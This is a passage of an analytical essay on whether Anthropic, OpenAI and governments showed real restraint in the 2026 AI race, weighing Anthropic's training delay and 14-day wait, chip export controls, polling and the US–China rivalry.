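In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) treated the delay as the main news in the second essay. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) gives those dates and adds that Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could work on its successors. Anthropic's own wait before allowing such work is between a sixth and a quarter as long.

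In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too small to discuss. After the first essay, he had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer. He supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

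Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Suppose research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 14/*r* days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 14(1 − 1/*r*) days. They lose 7 days if the new model doubles their speed, and less than 3 if it makes them 25% faster. The effective delay grows as models get better at research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down, but it never exceeds 14 days per model.

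The six-week delay is probably the larger concession. It is also harder to judge, because only Anthropic knew when it would otherwise have started training. Companies also postpone training for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a flaw in the data. The delay would be much better evidence if the embedded evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had really planned to start in November.

Planned spending on AI gives little sign of a slowdown. By Fortune's count in October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, about six times the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. But much of the computing power will serve paying customers, and companies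 had committed some of the money before September. A company could also buy all the chips it planned to and still take longer to check each model.

New models are also weak evidence of racing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Both companies had presumably done much of the work before their leaders called for a slowdown, and pacing never meant stopping releases. But the releases show that neither company held back a product that was ready to sell. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented several products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

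Altman also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may make it easier for the company to slow down later, because a company without public shareholders has less need to please investors every quarter. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and it can use that money to keep racing.

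The chip rule is the clearest example of a government competing while talking about cooperation. Anyone shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil now needs an American licence, unless the chips are going to a data centre owned by an American company. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to obtain licences or face restrictions. Online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

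Amodei wants both strict chip controls and a slower pace. The two are compatible, because a country can slow a rival without racing, and a country with a longer lead can be more cautious. But the controls also show Chinese leaders that America means to stay ahead, which gives them more reason to hurry. Asia Times reported over the summer that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks. Washington did tighten them, which will make it easier for those commentators to persuade others next time.

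The rule may also have been a bargaining move, since Trump had announced or threatened technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Beijing. His officials disagreed about it. The Commerce Department, which normally handles such controls, pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Trump said that some of his people wanted to be friendly with China and others wanted a fight, and that both views were acceptable. A Chinese official would have learned very little from this about how likely the United States was to hold back.

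### What the public said

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI is developing too fast. This is easy to say because the question did not mention any drawback to slowing down. A poll for Politico came closer to the real choice by asking whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Respondents split on that question, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

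These two answers are hard to reconcile, and some people must have given both. If half the respondents rejected slowing down, for example, at least 13 per cent of the whole sample both thought AI might destroy humanity and were unwilling to risk falling behind. These people may consider the disaster unlikely, or think it would be worse if a rival's AI caused it. Americans' views of nuclear weapons show a similar gap.

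A politician reading these polls would see little danger in calling for a slowdown and a good deal of danger in letting China get ahead. Trump and Johnson behaved roughly this way, accepting voluntary safety measures but not a limit on speed.

The available Chinese surveys cover different questions. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that Chinese leaders feel less public pressure to slow down. The Ipsos figures don't show whether Chinese citizens would favour slowing down if America did.

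### Why the companies asked to slow down

The companies had a lot to lose by sounding alarmed. Anthropic and OpenAI were each preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared. Yet several fierce competitors publicly agreed within a day that their own products were improving too fast. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Karpf, one of his harsher critics, thinks his concern is genuine.

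This is the best case for a change in motives, but Amodei's own explanation suggests that his judgment of the situation changed instead. He rejected a pause in 2023 and asked for a slowdown in 2026 because, he says, the models had changed and he had seen new evidence. He had worried about AI's risks since at least 2016, and his fears and ambitions had stayed much the same. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", which suggests that he still cared about winning.

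Ordinary self-interest can explain most of what followed. Companies that expect a reckless race to hurt them will want everyone to slow down but hesitate to go first. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. His description fits a stag hunt better, because in a prisoner's dilemma such assurance would not change either company's choice.

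Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed, believes the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Ma and the companies disagree about what the companies would do if a rival stopped, and statements cannot settle that. An agreement with inspectors would help settle it, because a company that only wanted to exploit the others would look for reasons not to join.

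Anthropic's small steps also look like conditional cooperation, in which a cautious player often begins with a small concession and waits to see whether others copy it. Amodei hopes rivals will copy Anthropic in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. But he admits that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superhuman AI along with it. He also considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from good enough.

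A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wants to protect its position. Karpf observes that the company was winning when it proposed to slow the race, that it already did much of the testing it wanted the law to require of others, and that it was not worried enough to delay its share sale. Anthropic has since gone public. The second essay is harder to explain this way. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and that he wants AI companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with the law. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more risk. A company that wanted only to shut out competitors would be more likely to ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it.

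A company's place in the race also explains little about why it supported a slowdown, because any position can be read as a selfish motive. Anthropic's support looks selfish because a slowdown would preserve its lead, but so does the other companies' support, because a slowdown would give them time to catch up. Comparing what each company gave up with what it stood to gain would be better evidence of its motives, but by December most had given up nothing that outsiders could see.

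### Whether the target was China

Many Chinese commentators thought the calls were really about China, and Amodei gave them good reasons to think so. In the essay that called for global coordination, he also asked Washington to strengthen its chip controls and to stop Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that the safety argument was packaging for companies whose enormous investments had not given them a decisive lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was "self-serving editorializing" and appeared just as the gap between the two countries' models was shrinking. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the gap at 2.7 per cent.

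The American government rejected the slowdown, which weakens this account. If officials had seen a slowdown as a way to hold China back, they would have had good reason to support it. Qi's experts answer that both sides in Washington want American dominance and disagree only about how to get it. That may be true, but it means the experts would have interpreted support for a slowdown and opposition to it in the same way. No American statement could have changed their minds, which is how Kahneman and Renshon say people reason about a rival they distrust.

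Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced a slowdown of six weeks, though Ma could fairly argue that this is too little to count.

Some Western researchers doubted there was much of a race with China to slow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superhuman AI, and that it seemed more interested in getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. In his view, American companies and politicians exaggerated the contest, which helped them argue against regulation and could frighten China into racing.

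Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters as much as people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, which takes decades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers, largely because it had more engineers who could put new machinery to work in ordinary businesses. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months is worth little, and a government that understood this would have less reason to race.

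The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what leading in AI would mean. He argues that Amodei does not show how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why models should matter more than energy, manufacturing and allies. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes so powerful that nothing else matters, it is not obvious that the country that built it would still control it.

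Ding's argument is weakest, and Amodei's strongest, on the possibility that AI could improve itself. Steam engines and electric motors did not design better versions of themselves. If AI can, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, and history would be a poor guide. By December, nobody had settled how far self-improvement would go.

Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right about China, but there could still be a race. A country can race against a rival that is not racing, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. Trump, Johnson and Bessent all gave China as a reason not to slow down, so America was racing by their own account. Forlini quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thinks Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power, which sounds like ambition as much as fear. The American companies would also be competing with one another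 even without China.

If the contest with China is partly imaginary, that is fairly good news, because leaders can correct a mistaken belief much faster than anyone could change a human disposition. But they would have to want to know whether China is really racing, and a company that might face regulation or a president who wants to win has little reason to investigate.

### The tests for change

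In 2026, only Anthropic's 14-day wait and its training delay can count as restraint. Everything else was talk, a safety procedure, a financial decision or an attempt to slow someone else down.

Anthropic passes that test because it acted alone, without making either step conditional on OpenAI or China doing the same. This also separates the second essay from the first, where everything that would have slowed development depended on other people.

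It is not yet clear whether Anthropic gave up enough to matter, though the early signs are poor. Parekh reports that its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the company had given up its lead. For now the steps resemble the easy restraint in the earlier Bayesian example, which moved the estimate only a little. The steps would deserve more weight if a rival overtook Anthropic because of the six weeks.

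The steps do not show that a company would hold back when nobody could check. Amodei announced them publicly, earned some credit for them and had outside evaluators on site, so concern for reputation can explain them as well as conscience can. Some other company may have quietly shelved a dangerous project, but if so, nobody outside it would know.

The calls also fail the test of whether a competitor will hold back while it is behind. Anthropic was ahead, by Karpf's account. China was generally behind, and its government showed no interest in slowing down. Musk's and Hassabis's agreement would be impressive if their companies had slowed down before catching up.

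It is too soon to say whether the restraint will last. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and had announced it only days earlier. The political setting may not last long either. The Republicans lost heavily in November's midterm elections. The White House accord rests on moral obligation, so it depends a good deal on the people involved, and the head of Nvidia, who signed it in September, had resigned by mid-November.

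The hardest test is whether leaders held back even though they thought they could win safely. Amodei's essays don't meet it, because he argues for going slower on the ground that going faster endangers everyone, including Anthropic. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A perfectly selfish person with those beliefs might do the same, so this kind of restraint isn't evidence that people have changed. The world would still be much safer if leaders held back because they understood the danger.

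Restraint also had not spread far enough to stop a race. Six companies signed the accord, but none of the leading Chinese developers did. When one company delays by six weeks, its competitors have that time to catch up or move ahead.

Several upcoming events will provide better evidence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January. Anthropic's delayed training should begin in January, and the 90-day period for foreign data centres to get licences ends in mid-February. The most revealing evidence may come if a competitor releases a better model during Anthropic's 14-day wait, because Anthropic's managers would then have to decide whether to finish the wait.
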